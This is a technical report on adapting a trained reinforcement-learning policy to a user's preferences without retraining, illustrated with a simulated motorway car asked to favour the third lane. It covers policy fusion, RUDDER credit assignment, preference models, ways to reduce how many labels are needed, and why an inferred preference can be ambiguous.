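# Adapting a trained reinforcement-learning policy to a user's preferences without retraining

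## The problem and what "without retraining" means

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number rating the result, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that bring higher numbers. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Researchers have trained policies to play video games, drive simulated cars and move robot arms. A policy can do such a task very well but in a way that a particular user dislikes, because the ratings did not account for that user's preferences. The methods described here change how the task is done without changing the trained policy itself.

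This report uses a driving experiment from Palattuparambil, Karimpanal and Rana's *Dynamic Policy Fusion for User Alignment Without Re-Interaction* (2024) as its example throughout. They trained a policy to drive a car on a simulated motorway as fast as possible without collisions. In runs of 50 time steps, the car seldom crashed and spent about 11 steps in the third lane. The policy does what it was trained to do, but suppose the user prefers the third lane. They want the car to spend much more time there while driving just as fast and safely.

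The task policy is the original policy. Combining it with the user's wish gives the adapted policy, which drives the car. Some methods first turn the wish into a separate intent policy, which would steer the car to the third lane regardless of anything else.

### Definitions and formulas

The definitions are standard and match those in *Part 1* of OpenAI's introductory course. A state s describes the situation at one moment. In the driving case, it is a list of 26 numbers, including the positions and speeds of five nearby vehicles and the car's current lane. An action a is here one of five moves: change lane left, change lane right, speed up, slow down, or do nothing. After each action, the environment (in this case, the simulator) moves to a new state. A trajectory τ records the states and actions of one run in order, (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …). A full motorway run has 50 actions. A policy π(a|s)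 gives the probability of taking action a in state s. For example, π(third lane|s) = 0.25 means that in state s the car moves to the third lane one time in four.

The reward r is the number the environment returns after each step. *Highway*, the Farama Foundation's documentation of the motorway simulator, lists the default amounts as −1 for a collision, up to 0.4 for speeds between 20 and 30 metres per second, and up to 0.1 for keeping to the right. A car at 25 metres per second in the leftmost lane earns half of 0.4, which is 0.2. The simulator's code then rescales rewards from between −1 and 0.5 to between 0 and 1, so 0.2 becomes (0.2 + 1) / 1.5 = 0.8.

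The return is the total reward of a trajectory, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

R(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, rewards of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 give a return of 0.8 + 0.81 + 0.81 = 2.42. The goal of ordinary reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

A Q-value is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy π from then on:

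Q(s, a) = E[R(τ) | s₀ = s, a₀ = a]

If moving to the third lane leads to a return of 9 in 90% of cases, and a return of 3 in the other 10% because another car is in the way, its Q-value is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 3 = 8.4. This value depends on what the car does afterwards, so a Q-value computed for one policy can be wrong for another. This is a problem when combining Q-values from different policies.

A Boltzmann policy turns Q-values into probabilities:

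π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) / T) / Σ exp(Q(s, b) / T), where the sum runs over all actions b

The temperature T sets how strongly high Q-values win. Take a state with three sensible actions, whose Q-values are 9.0, 8.4 and 7.8:

| Action | Q-value | Probability at T = 0.06 | At T = 0.6 | At T = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep lane | 9.0 | 0.99995 | 0.665 | 0.367 |
| Move to third lane | 8.4 | 0.00005 | 0.245 | 0.332 |
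| Slow down | 7.8 | almost 0 | 0.090 | 0.301 |

Palattuparambil and colleagues used T = 0.6 for their motorway task policy. At that temperature, the third lane has a non-negligible probability. At T = 0.06, with the same Q-values, that probability is close to zero. A Boltzmann policy gives every action some probability, but its support, meaning the behaviour to which it gives more than negligible probability, can still be very narrow.

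The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one policy lies from another in a given state:

D(π‖π′) = Σ π(a|s) log(π(a|s) / π′(a|s))

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree. If the adapted policy swaps the first two probabilities in the T = 0.6 column, so that the car moves to the third lane with probability 0.665 and keeps its lane with probability 0.245, the divergence is 0.42. D(π‖π′) generally differs from D(π′‖π), and it is infinite if π′ rules out an action that π sometimes takes. A small divergence means that the two policies act alike, but their performance can still differ greatly because a single rare action can cause a crash.

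Last comes the maximum-entropy objective, which many adaptation methods assume. Entropy, H(π) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), is a measure of randomness. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning pays for it alongside the reward, at a rate α:

J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ(rₜ + αH(π(·|sₜ)))]

For a single decision with the Q-values above and α = 0.6, always keeping the lane scores 9.0, with no entropy bonus. Choosing uniformly scores 8.4 + 0.6 × 1.10 = 9.06. The Boltzmann probabilities at T = 0.6 score 8.75 + 0.6 × 0.83, or about 9.24, which is the highest possible score. In general, the best policy under the objective is a Boltzmann policy with temperature α and Q-values that count future entropy as well as future reward.

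Li, Tang and colleagues, in *Residual Q-Learning*, turn that fact around:

Q(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + a constant that depends only on the state

So we can calculate the gaps between Q-values from the action probabilities. In the example, 0.6 × log(0.665 / 0.245) = 0.6, which is 9.0 − 8.4. Someone who has only the policy can therefore work out which actions its training favoured and by how much, up to the scale α, without knowing the reward. This requires the policy to be the optimum of a maximum-entropy objective. Palattuparambil and colleagues trained theirs with deep Q-learning, which maximises reward alone, and applied the Boltzmann formula afterwards. Their probabilities have the Boltzmann form but are computed from ordinary Q-values, so guarantees proved for maximum-entropy policies do not automatically apply.

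### Why not put the wish in the reward and train again?

The motorway simulator's default reward already has a lane term, so someone could change it to favour the third lane, but they would have to choose its weight. The default gives 0.1 for the rightmost lane and 0.4 for full speed, but those values don't show how much the third lane is worth to this user. If the weight is too small, the car leaves the lane whenever another is slightly faster, and if it is too large, the car stays behind a slow lorry for the whole run. A user can recognise a good drive on seeing one without knowing what the weight should be. Other preferences are harder to write down. Palattuparambil and colleagues mention travellers who would accept a longer trip for a quieter, less congested route, and a route planner's reward may contain no variable for quiet.

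The original reward may be missing too. Li and colleagues mainly study policies that imitate human demonstrations, for which nobody wrote a reward. In *Residual-MPPI*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) worked on GT Sophy 1.0, a policy that outraces the best human players of the game Gran Turismo Sport. They had its network but could not use the complicated reward it was trained on. They wanted the car to stop cutting across the grass. The extra reward that expresses such a preference is called the residual reward. Training on it alone would be a mistake, because the easiest way for the car to stay on the track is to stand still.

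Retraining also requires a lot of new experience. Wang and colleagues collected more than 80,000 laps to teach GT Sophy the new behavior by further reinforcement learning. At two minutes a lap, that is about 110 days of driving. A company can collect that much by running many copies of a simulator, but it is impractical for someone with one real car. After 2,000 laps, the policy in training still could not finish a lap. Their alternative, which plans with the old policy instead of training a new one, used about 2,100 laps in total.

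These figures don't establish a general rule. *PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) retrained a robot-arm policy on a user's choices among the policy's own runs. After 150 trajectories on the real robot, the height at which it carried an object rose from 10.7 to 19.8 centimetres. Retraining is often unavailable because the reward or the experience is missing. Where a user can supply judgements and the robot can practise safely, the case against retraining is much weaker.

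### Four meanings of "without retraining"

A method can deserve the phrase in one of these senses and fail it in the others:

- Frozen weights: nobody changes the numbers inside the task policy's network.
- No new interaction: nobody runs anything in the environment to gather fresh data.
- No original reward: the method works for someone who has never seen the reward behind the task policy.
- No learning: nobody trains anything, whether a policy, a model of the user or a model of the environment.

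Freezing the policy's weights is the easiest form of "without retraining" to offer. The old policy stays available if the new behaviour disappoints, and one policy can serve many users. But a method can freeze the task policy and still require a great deal of training. Although Li and colleagues leave the task policy unchanged and only look up its action probabilities, two of their three algorithms train another network through new runs in the environment. *Residual Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also trains a new policy when customising an old one. Building on the old policy takes less training than starting from scratch, but it is still reinforcement learning, with the training demands that the racing game illustrates.

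Palattuparambil and colleagues adapt a policy without changing its weights. They call their method "zero-shot", meaning that it needs no new interactions with the environment. It reuses 2,000 trajectories from the task policy's training, so it requires that somebody saved them. Each trajectory has a score for how well it meets the user's preference, and a recurrent neural network (an LSTM, which reads a trajectory step by step) is trained to predict these scores. The network's outputs then act as Q-values for the intent policy. A program computed the scores by counting how often each trajectory met the preference. At one decision per second, the simulator's default, a human judge would need up to 28 hours just to watch 2,000 full runs. The researchers also chose the settings of the fusion step by trial and error, which normally means driving with each setting, so their claim of no new interaction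 applies to inferring the preference but not to this tuning.

A policy can also be retrained without new interaction. As a comparison, Palattuparambil and colleagues added the inferred lane rewards to the rewards in their stored data, weighting the task and the user's preference equally, and trained a new policy on the result without collecting more data. The new policy spent 11.6 of 50 steps in the third lane, compared with 10.9 for the task policy, so its lane use barely changed. This result comes from one weighting in one simulator, so it is weak evidence against retraining on stored data in general, but it does show that adding a preference to the reward is not enough to guarantee that the policy will follow it.

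Doing without the original reward is more common, thanks to the link between probabilities and Q-values, but the residual reward still has to come from somewhere. Li and colleagues write it by hand. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes a user with an emergency stop. Each stop counts as a reward of −1, and the robot repeats rounds of running and updating until its performance is acceptable. *MEReQ* (2024) infers the residual reward from the moments at which a person intervenes. Both methods update the policy without using the original reward. Rho and colleagues don't need the original reward either, but they change the weights, collect new runs and train repeatedly.

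Very few methods involve no learning at all, and those that come close depend on something supplied from outside. One of Li and colleagues' algorithms trains nothing and searches ahead through possible futures, but in their motorway test it used the simulator's exact dynamics. The racing planner trains no policy, but its model of how the car moves came from about 2,000 laps of data. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) intervenes while a frozen robot policy is generating its output, which requires an operator who can state and rank the requirements.

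Robots that take instructions in plain language look closest to the ideal. *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* (Pan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adapts to a written instruction, such as "put the can into the shelf", without further training. The system translates the sentence into a rule about which steps may follow which, and deletes the parts of the robot's task plan that break the rule. It then replays stored demonstrations to find movements that suit the remaining plan. The low-level controller stays frozen. The robot followed the preference 92.5% of the time in real-world tests and 70.9% in simulation. However, the designers had to build and train the policy from the start as a visible plan on top of a controller, and an ordinary policy network has no such plan to edit. The translation also depends on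 a vision-language model, a large pretrained network that handles images and text.

### Choosing a route by what one has

The options depend mainly on how much access there is to the task policy. Someone with its Q-values can compute action probabilities at any temperature, and someone with the probabilities can draw samples. Probabilities, however, reveal only the gaps between Q-values, and only for a Boltzmann policy. That is still enough for many purposes. For example, raising all the probabilities to a power and rescaling them to sum to one is equivalent to changing the temperature, so a method that fuses two Boltzmann policies can work from probabilities alone. Samples provide much less information. At T = 0.06 in the example, it would take about 22,000 draws from the same state, on average, to see one move to the third lane, and a policy that always takes its top action would never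 make that move.

The kind and amount of input a user can give matter just as much. Palattuparambil and colleagues found that performance dropped with fewer scored trajectories, so their method suits a user willing to score many of them, or a preference that a program can score. A user who will make a few dozen choices at a time, or press a stop button, needs a method that collects new runs. A user who can state the preference exactly may not need to judge any trajectories.

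| Access to the task policy | Data or model at hand | What the user gives | Route | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-values, or action probabilities | Stored trajectories | Many scores, about 2,000 | Infer an intent policy and fuse it with the task policy | Palattuparambil and colleagues |
| Action probabilities | A simulator or a dynamics model | A residual reward | Plan ahead at every step | Li and colleagues; Wang and colleagues on the racing game |
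| Action probabilities | New runs in the environment | A residual reward, or interventions that reveal one | Learn a correction to the task policy | Li and colleagues; *MEReQ* |
| Samples, and control over how the policy generates them | A way to score candidate motions | Stated requirements in order of priority | Steer the sampling | *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* |
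| A task plan that one can edit, over a frozen controller | Stored demonstrations and a vision-language model | A sentence | Edit the plan | Pan and colleagues |
| Weights that one may change | New runs in the environment | Few labels, about 150 trajectories | Retrain on the preferred runs | Rho and colleagues |

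## Inferring the user's wish from judgements of whole trajectories

A user can watch a drive and judge how well it suits them, but the car has to choose one move at a time. Building an intent policy therefore requires collecting judgements of whole runs and working out from them which individual moves the user would favour.

### What to ask the user for

A numerical score can give the most information per run because it shows how much better one run is than another. Palattuparambil and colleagues score drives with a counting program. If the user prefers the third lane, a drive with 30 steps in that lane scores 30 and one with 11 scores 11. Steps in an unwanted lane count as negative.

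People rate less consistently than a program does. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), 50 people gave numerical feedback on three games in real time. For eight snippets from each game, the researchers found the most similar snippet at least 100 time steps away. The matched snippets looked nearly identical, yet their ratings differed widely. Rating in real time may explain some of the difference, since raters also react to what came just before. But Palattuparambil and colleagues expect similar trouble when users score whole runs, because tired users would score more arbitrarily and the runs a user has just watched could bias the next score.

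A choice between two trajectories is easier to give. The usual way to interpret it is the Bradley–Terry model, which treats the choice as a noisy comparison of two hidden totals:

P(user prefers A to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Here R(A) is the total reward of trajectory A under the user's own, unknown reward function. Suppose each third-lane step is worth 0.1 to the user. Between drives with 30 and 11 such steps, the difference in total reward is 1.9, and the model predicts that the user picks the first 87% of the time. Between drives with 12 and 11 steps, it predicts 52.5%. Fitting the model means finding the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. The more consistently the user chooses, the stronger the fitted preference. If they chose the 12-step drive over the 11-step drive nearly every time, the fitted value of a third-lane step would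 be far higher than 0.1. Adding the same constant to every total leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the choices only provide information about differences between totals.

*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) adds two numbers that describe the competence of the person choosing. The first, which multiplies the difference inside σ, measures how deliberately they choose. At zero their answers are random, and at very high values they always favour the trajectory with the larger total. The second measures how close their idea of the reward is to the true one, and it matters most when somebody other than the user makes the comparisons.

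When the user chooses among more than two trajectories, the standard extension makes the probability of choosing trajectory k proportional to exp(R(k)). *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) applies this kind of choice model to unfinished trajectories, so the user compares only the openings. That saves viewing time, but the opening of a drive may show little about lane habits. Rho and colleagues instead ask the user to pick the best few runs from a batch. There are 120 ways to pick three runs from ten, so one answer can give up to 6.9 bits of information, compared with at most one bit from a single pair, but the user has to watch all ten runs.

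*CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) uses directional corrections to single actions instead of judgements of whole trajectories. Each label gives the direction in which an action should have changed, such as "more to the left", or is zero if the action was already correct. A neural network learns to predict a small correction in that direction for any state and action. In the main test, a four-legged robot must walk to a goal without hitting anything. The frozen task policy proposes a heading, and the network corrects it repeatedly until the corrections become negligible or reach a set number. With corrections of 2°, a 20° turn takes ten. Each correction moves the heading further from those that were labelled, so *CueLearner* also collects labels on corrected headings and caps the total change.

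| Test in simulation | Success before | Success after | Other effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass obstacles on the user's preferred side | 80% | 83% | Preferred side taken in 96% of cases, up from 48% |
| Compensate for a distance sensor rotated by 15° | 72% | 82% | Collisions fell from 24% to 15% |
| Adapt to a very different building, changes up to 60° | 68% | 65% | Collisions rose from 4% to 8% |
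| The same building, changes up to 180° | 68% | 61% | Collisions rose from 4% to 21% |

The first two tests took about 500 labels each. The last two failed because the building required large changes of direction. A path-planning program with the same 180° of freedom reached 93%, so good corrections existed but the network did not learn them.

Schiavi and colleagues also report that it took five to ten times as many scalar labels as directional ones to achieve the same result. They were training new policies, and their scalar labels marked single actions as good or bad, so the comparison doesn't show how directional labels compare with scores for whole runs. Most of the feedback came from programs that could compute a good action. In the one experiment with human labels, the researchers themselves gave 500 labels in under 40 minutes, or less than five seconds each. They used these to train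 a new policy, which they then ran on a real robot.

This feedback takes little effort to give, but it requires actions that vary smoothly, such as a heading, so it doesn't suit the motorway car, which has five separate moves. The user must also know what the robot should have done at that moment. Someone who likes the third lane may not know whether the car should move over now or after passing the next lorry.

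### Which trajectories to show

Using logs from the task policy's training requires no new interaction. The logs are also more varied than the finished policy's drives, because a policy tries many moves while learning. But they must contain the behaviour the user wants. If no logged car ever entered the third lane, every drive would score zero and the scores could not be used to learn how to get there. The third lane is an easy case, since even the finished task policy spends about 11 of 50 steps in it. For a rarer wish, it makes sense to check how many of the logged drives show the behaviour before asking anyone to score them.

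Another weakness of training logs is that many of the runs are bad, and a user who compares a crash with a safe drive will pick the safe one regardless of which lanes the car used. *Latent Embedding Adaptation for Human Preference Alignment in Diffusion Planners* (Ng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem in its test with real users by first training a set of policies to make a simulated two-legged figure walk well in different ways, then showing users pairs of runs from those policies. Since all the runs were good, users' choices mostly reflected style. However, producing these policies required extra training.

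The alternative is to make new runs for the user to judge. The algorithm of Agnihotri and colleagues starts from stored comparisons and computes the probability of each possible reward and of each possible model of how the environment responds to actions. In every round it draws two guesses from these probabilities, works out the best policy for each, runs both policies once and asks the user which run was better. When the two guesses lead to different behaviour, the user sees the difference and chooses between them. The algorithm uses each answer to update the probabilities.

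They tested the algorithm on two small standard problems, *RiverSwim*, in which a swimmer moves against a current, and *MountainCar*, in which a car with a weak engine must get out of a valley. Starting from 1,000 stored comparisons, it ended with better policies than two earlier methods. One of those methods could not use the stored comparisons, so part of the advantage came from the extra data. The proof that the final policy approaches the best one as rounds accumulate covers only finite sets of states and actions, so it does not apply to the motorway car's 26 continuous numbers. The algorithm also computes new policies instead of keeping the old one, and it has to try out its guesses in the environment, which is harmless in a simulator but unacceptable on a public road.

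### From one final score to credit for each action

Suppose the user has scored a set of logged drives. A score of 3 for a whole drive does not show which moves earned it. Palattuparambil and colleagues solve this problem with RUDDER, a method that Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) developed for tasks in which the reward arrives long after the action that caused it.

The method works in three steps:

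1. Train an LSTM, which remembers the earlier steps of a run, to predict the final score after every step.
2. For each step, subtract the previous prediction from the new one, taking the prediction before the first step as zero.
3. Credit the action at that step with the difference.

Take a five-step drive in which the car spends the last three steps in the third lane, for a score of 3:

| Step | Move | Predicted final score | Credit |
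|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Speed up | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | Change to the third lane | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 4 | Do nothing | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 5 | Do nothing | 3.0 | 0.4 |

After step 3, the car has earned one point, and the network predicts only another 0.4 because many logged cars soon left the lane again. After step 4, the car has two points, and the network predicts another 0.6. Speeding up did not change the prediction, so it gets no credit. The first 0.5 has little to do with the first move, since it is roughly what the network predicts for any drive that starts this way.

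The credits sum to 3 because every prediction except the last is added once and subtracted once. If the user had given the drive 3.5, the last prediction would be 0.5 too low, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues would add the missing 0.5 as an extra reward at the end. With that correction, each run's total equals its score. Any policy therefore has the same expected total as before, and the policy that was best under the original scores is still the best. This holds even if the network spreads the credit badly, though learning is then slower.

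They also prove what ideal credit looks like. Its expected value at each step is the difference between two consecutive Q-values:

E[credit at step t] = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

With such credit, an action's entire effect on the score appears immediately. A learner can then rank the actions in a state by averaging each action's immediate credits, without tracing rewards back through dozens of steps.

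Palattuparambil and colleagues use a small LSTM with 64 units and fix two of its internal gates open, so that the network cannot discard what it has stored. Let l be the user's score, Q̃ₜ the prediction after step t, and H the last step, counting from 0. The loss that training minimises is

L = Lₘ + (L_c + Lₑ) / 10

- Lₘ = (l − Q̃_H)² is the main term. It penalises an error in the last prediction.
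- L_c is the average of (l − Q̃ₜ)² over all steps. It penalises errors in the earlier predictions too.
- Lₑ is the average of (Q̃ₜ₊₃ − βₜ)², where βₜ is a second output of the network, which forecasts at step t what the main prediction will be three steps later.

In the example, Lₘ is zero because the last prediction is exactly 3. The five errors in L_c are 2.5, 2.5, 1.6, 0.4 and 0, and their squares average 3.04. With only five steps, Lₑ has two terms, for the predictions 2.6 and 3.0. If the second output had forecast 2.0 and 2.5, Lₑ would be 0.305 and the total would be 0 + (3.04 + 0.305) / 10, or about 0.33.

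L_c has a small weight, but it matters because the main term does not constrain the predictions in the middle of a run, and the credits come from those predictions. L_c pulls each of them towards the final score as early as the evidence allows. The network's input covers only the run so far, so its best possible prediction is the average score of the logged runs that began in the same way.

The evidence that RUDDER finds the right actions comes mainly from tasks with known rewards. In one artificial task, only the first two moves mattered and the reward came 20 steps later. Arjona-Medina and colleagues needed about 1,100 runs to solve it with RUDDER and about 187,000 with a standard form of Q-learning. The advantage was much smaller on 52 Atari games. Adding RUDDER to an ordinary training algorithm sped up learning in 32 of them and slowed it in 20. The researchers warn that the LSTM has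 trouble with very long sequences and that the method can produce spurious rewards. An error in one prediction gives false credit to the action taken at that step.

*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) reviews several simpler ways to split a score. One divides the score equally, which would give every step of the example 0.6, including the two outside the third lane. Another looks for step rewards whose sums best match the scores of all runs. If the score only counts third-lane steps, this would work well and give one point to each such step, whereas RUDDER's forecast also gives credit for a move that leads to the lane later. For comparisons instead of scores, Agnihotri and colleagues use a cruder form of credit in their proofs, counting how often an action in a given state appears in preferred runs and subtracting how often it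 appears in rejected ones.

### What the resulting Q-value means

Palattuparambil and colleagues build the intent policy by using the network to predict the score after each possible action in each state. They treat these predictions as Q-values and turn them into a Boltzmann policy. The predictions include points earned earlier in the drive, but these are the same for every action, so they cancel out.

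Such a Q-value predicts the score under the behaviour that produced the log, which can rank actions differently from the score the car would get by pursuing the wish well. Suppose a slow lorry is ahead in the third lane. Logged cars that moved into that lane at once stayed there for 3 steps on average before leaving to pass the lorry. Those that sped up and passed the lorry first rarely moved over afterwards, and averaged 1 step in the lane. The network therefore gives moving over now a value of 3 and speeding up a value of 1. A car pursuing a wish for the third lane would pass the lorry first and then stay in the lane for 25 steps, but hardly any logged car did that, so the predicted score for speeding up remains low.

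The original method reduces this problem by repeating the training. As the policy improves, it produces new runs, the LSTM learns from them, and the forecasts come to reflect the better behaviour. The fusion method skips this loop to avoid needing new runs, so it gets only one round of improvement. By a standard result in reinforcement learning, always taking the action with the highest Q-value does at least as well as the policy those Q-values describe. This holds only roughly here, because the forecasts are imperfect and the log mixes many stages of training. One round was enough for the third lane, where the intent policy alone spent 31.8 of 50 steps, compared with 10.9 for the task policy. But a car in the third lane earns its points immediately, so predicting them doesn't require looking far ahead. A wish that takes a long sequence of deliberate moves would be a harder test.

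Another problem is that each logged step shows the outcome of only one move, while the method needs forecasts for all five. For the other four, the network has to extrapolate from similar situations in which a logged car did make that move. If there were none, it still returns a number, without marking it as a guess, and the Boltzmann formula will favour the action if that number happens to be high. The network's memory makes this worse, because its forecast depends on the whole drive so far, and few logged drives share the history of an adapted car that has already spent 25 steps in the third lane.

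### How many labels this takes

The 2,000 scores in each experiment were exact counts. In Pong, where a game can last 1,000 steps, Palattuparambil and colleagues trained the LSTM on snippets of 50 steps and scored each snippet separately. This shortens the sequences the network has to handle, but it prevents any action from getting credit for anything that happens more than 50 steps later.

The drop in performance with fewer labels comes from what the paper calls an initial investigation. The paper does not test noisy or human scores, which would carry less information than exact counts. To reduce the scoring work, it suggests semi-supervised learning, in which a model trained on the scored runs scores the rest.

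### Getting by with fewer labels

Much of the work published in 2025 and 2026 reduces the number of labels needed by learning in advance how behaviour can vary, so the user only has to show which part of that range they prefer.

Ng and colleagues do this for a diffusion planner, a network that generates a whole trajectory by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. During training, the planner also receives a summary of the trajectory it is learning to reproduce, compressed into 16 numbers between 0 and 1. Similar trajectories get similar summaries. For a new user, they freeze all the planner's weights and search for two sets of 16 numbers. The first set best helps the planner reproduce the trajectories the user chose, and the second best helps it reproduce those the user rejected. To generate a new trajectory, they give the planner the first set and push the result slightly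 away from the second.

This method was tested with 10 to 100 comparisons on six simulated locomotion tasks. It improved on the unadapted planner even with 10 comparisons, and 50 were generally enough. Methods that fine-tuned the planner's weights often made it worse when they had few comparisons. In these tests, however, the preferred run of each pair was always the one with the higher task reward, so the planner was learning to do the task better rather than to match a user's style. The trial with human judges is closer to the motorway problem. Three people, one of whom had asked for "gentle hopping with moderately fast strides", each labelled 100 pairs of walking runs. They then picked the best match to their taste from trajectories generated by this method and two others, and chose this method's in the vast majority of cases.

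Three people is a small sample. The method also treats chosen runs as examples to reproduce and ignores the alternatives they were chosen over. If both runs in a pair were poor, the better one still counts as an example of what the user wants. The planner also needs an input for the 16 numbers from the start of training, so an existing policy network without one would have to be retrained.

Reward features put the prior knowledge in the model of the user and leave the policy out of it. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, assume that everyone judges by the same list of features and differs only in how much each one matters:

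R(A) = w · φ(A)

Here φ(A) lists the features of trajectory A, and w holds the user's weights. A network learns the features from comparisons made by many people. For a new user, the features stay fixed and only w needs to be estimated, which is ordinary logistic regression under the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the features are the share of time in the third lane and the number of lane changes, and the user's weights are 4 and −0.5. Drive A has a share of 0.6 and two lane changes, and drive B has a share of 0.2 and one lane change. The weighted difference between them is 4 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.1, so the model predicts that the user picks A 75% of the time. Estimating these two weights takes far fewer answers than estimating a whole network.

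They tested the method on text, using invented users who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a reply, such as its length or the number of adverbs. They trained the model on one group of these users and tested it on 500 others. With 10 comparisons from each new user, it predicted about 70% of their remaining choices. Two language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance with the same 10 examples in the prompt. Thirty comparisons were enough for good adaptation, and more helped only slightly. In another test, reward models trained on real people's preferences replaced the invented users, and the method matched or beat its alternatives in most cases.

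Barreto and colleagues also derive a bound on the model's error that can guide data collection. With a fixed number of people, the bound levels off as each person makes more comparisons. For a given total number of comparisons, it is lowest when each one comes from a different person. A car maker with thousands of customers could collect such data and then personalise a car to its user from a few dozen answers. A researcher with one car and one user would have to write the features by hand, because there are no other people's comparisons to learn them from.

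Choosing informative comparisons also reduces the number of labels needed, and it requires no data from other people. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, a comparison is useful when the trajectories differ strongly in their features and the answer is not nearly certain in advance. For a given difference in features, the information in an answer under the Bradley–Terry model is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that the user prefers the first trajectory. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0475 at p = 0.95, so the first comparison provides about five times as much information as the second.

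An answer can also be hard to predict because the user doesn't care. A common criterion, which *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) adapts to neural-network reward models, separates this indifference from uncertainty about what the user wants. It measures how uncertain the answer is overall and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the reward were known. Suppose the user is equally likely to want the third lane or a large gap to the car in front. For one pair of drives, they would choose A 90% of the time if they had the first wish and 10% if they had the second. Overall, both answers are equally likely, which gives 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the wish would leave 0.47 bits, so the question yields 0.53 bits of information. If they would choose A 50% of the time under either wish, the answer is just as uncertain but yields no information.

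This kind of selection works on old logs. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) uses comparisons to learn the goal of a controller that plans a short way ahead. With 20 pairs, picked from a fixed dataset for uncertainty and variety, the controller performed nearly as well as one trained on 280. This result comes from a single control problem, so the factor of 14 may not carry over to others. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also gathers trajectories first and then picks the informative pairs as a batch, so the user can answer them in one sitting without waiting for the algorithm after each answer.

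Two other methods change the question. *CRED* (2026) designs environments in which the possible wishes lead to visibly different runs. On the motorway, it could put a slow lorry in the third lane to see whether the user would rather stay behind it or leave the lane. The method requires a simulator and new runs. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) allows for users who attend to only some features. For each question, its model can set a feature's influence to zero, so a choice made while watching the lanes does not count as evidence that the user is indifferent to speed.

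Despite these savings, comparisons are harder to use for policy fusion because they yield a reward, while fusion needs Q-values for the intent policy. Deriving Q-values from a reward normally takes planning or more reinforcement learning, and Palattuparambil and colleagues chose RUDDER over learning from comparisons to avoid new runs. A possible workaround, in the spirit of their semi-supervised suggestion, is to fit a reward to a few dozen comparisons, use it to score all 2,000 logged drives, and train the LSTM on those scores. This would cut the user's work from a week of viewing to perhaps an hour, but the LSTM would also learn the fitted reward's mistakes.

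## Why the inferred wish may be wrong

More labels from the user reduce some errors in an inferred wish, but others would remain even with unlimited labels. These are harder to notice because the fitted model still reproduces the user's judgements.

### Several wishes can fit the same scores

Suppose that in the logged drives there are never lorries near the third lane, but there is always one alongside when the car uses another lane. Every step in the third lane is then also a step away from lorries. If the user values the lane at u per step and the distance from lorries at v, a drive with n such steps scores

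un + vn = (u + v)n

The scores determine u + v, but not u or v individually. A user who only cares about the lane (u = 1, v = 0) gives the same scores as one who only wants to avoid lorries (u = 0, v = 1), or one who prefers to be near lorries (u = 3, v = −2). Scoring another 2,000 such drives would not separate these wishes, but they conflict as soon as lorries use the third lane. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives an example from the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right. Agents trained there can learn to run to the right instead of getting the coin.

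Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much unlimited data can determine. They assume a finite number of states and actions, and judgements that really do follow the assumed model. Even exact scores for every possible run leave two things open. One is the reward for transitions that can never occur. The other is potential shaping, which moves reward between steps without changing the total:

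R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state, and Φ is any function of the state that is zero at the start and end of a run. If Φ is 1 in the second lane and 0 elsewhere, the car gains a point when it enters that lane and loses it when it leaves, ignoring discounting. This ambiguity doesn't affect an intent policy, because shaping lowers the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the Boltzmann probabilities stay the same.

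A user's comparisons between runs may not reveal the scale of the rewards. If the user always picks the run with the higher total, doubling every reward gives the same choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the user sometimes picks the run with the lower total, and how often this happens reveals the scale, so noisy choices can be more informative than perfect ones. The scale makes no difference if the car pursues only the inferred wish, but when someone adds the wish to the task reward, it determines how much speed the car gives up to stay in the preferred lane.

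Even error-free choices may not determine the best action when outcomes are uncertain. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give an example with a safe action worth 0 and a risky one that is equally likely to win or to lose 10. The risky action is better if the win is worth 11 but worse if it is worth 9, and the user ranks the three outcomes in the same order in both cases.

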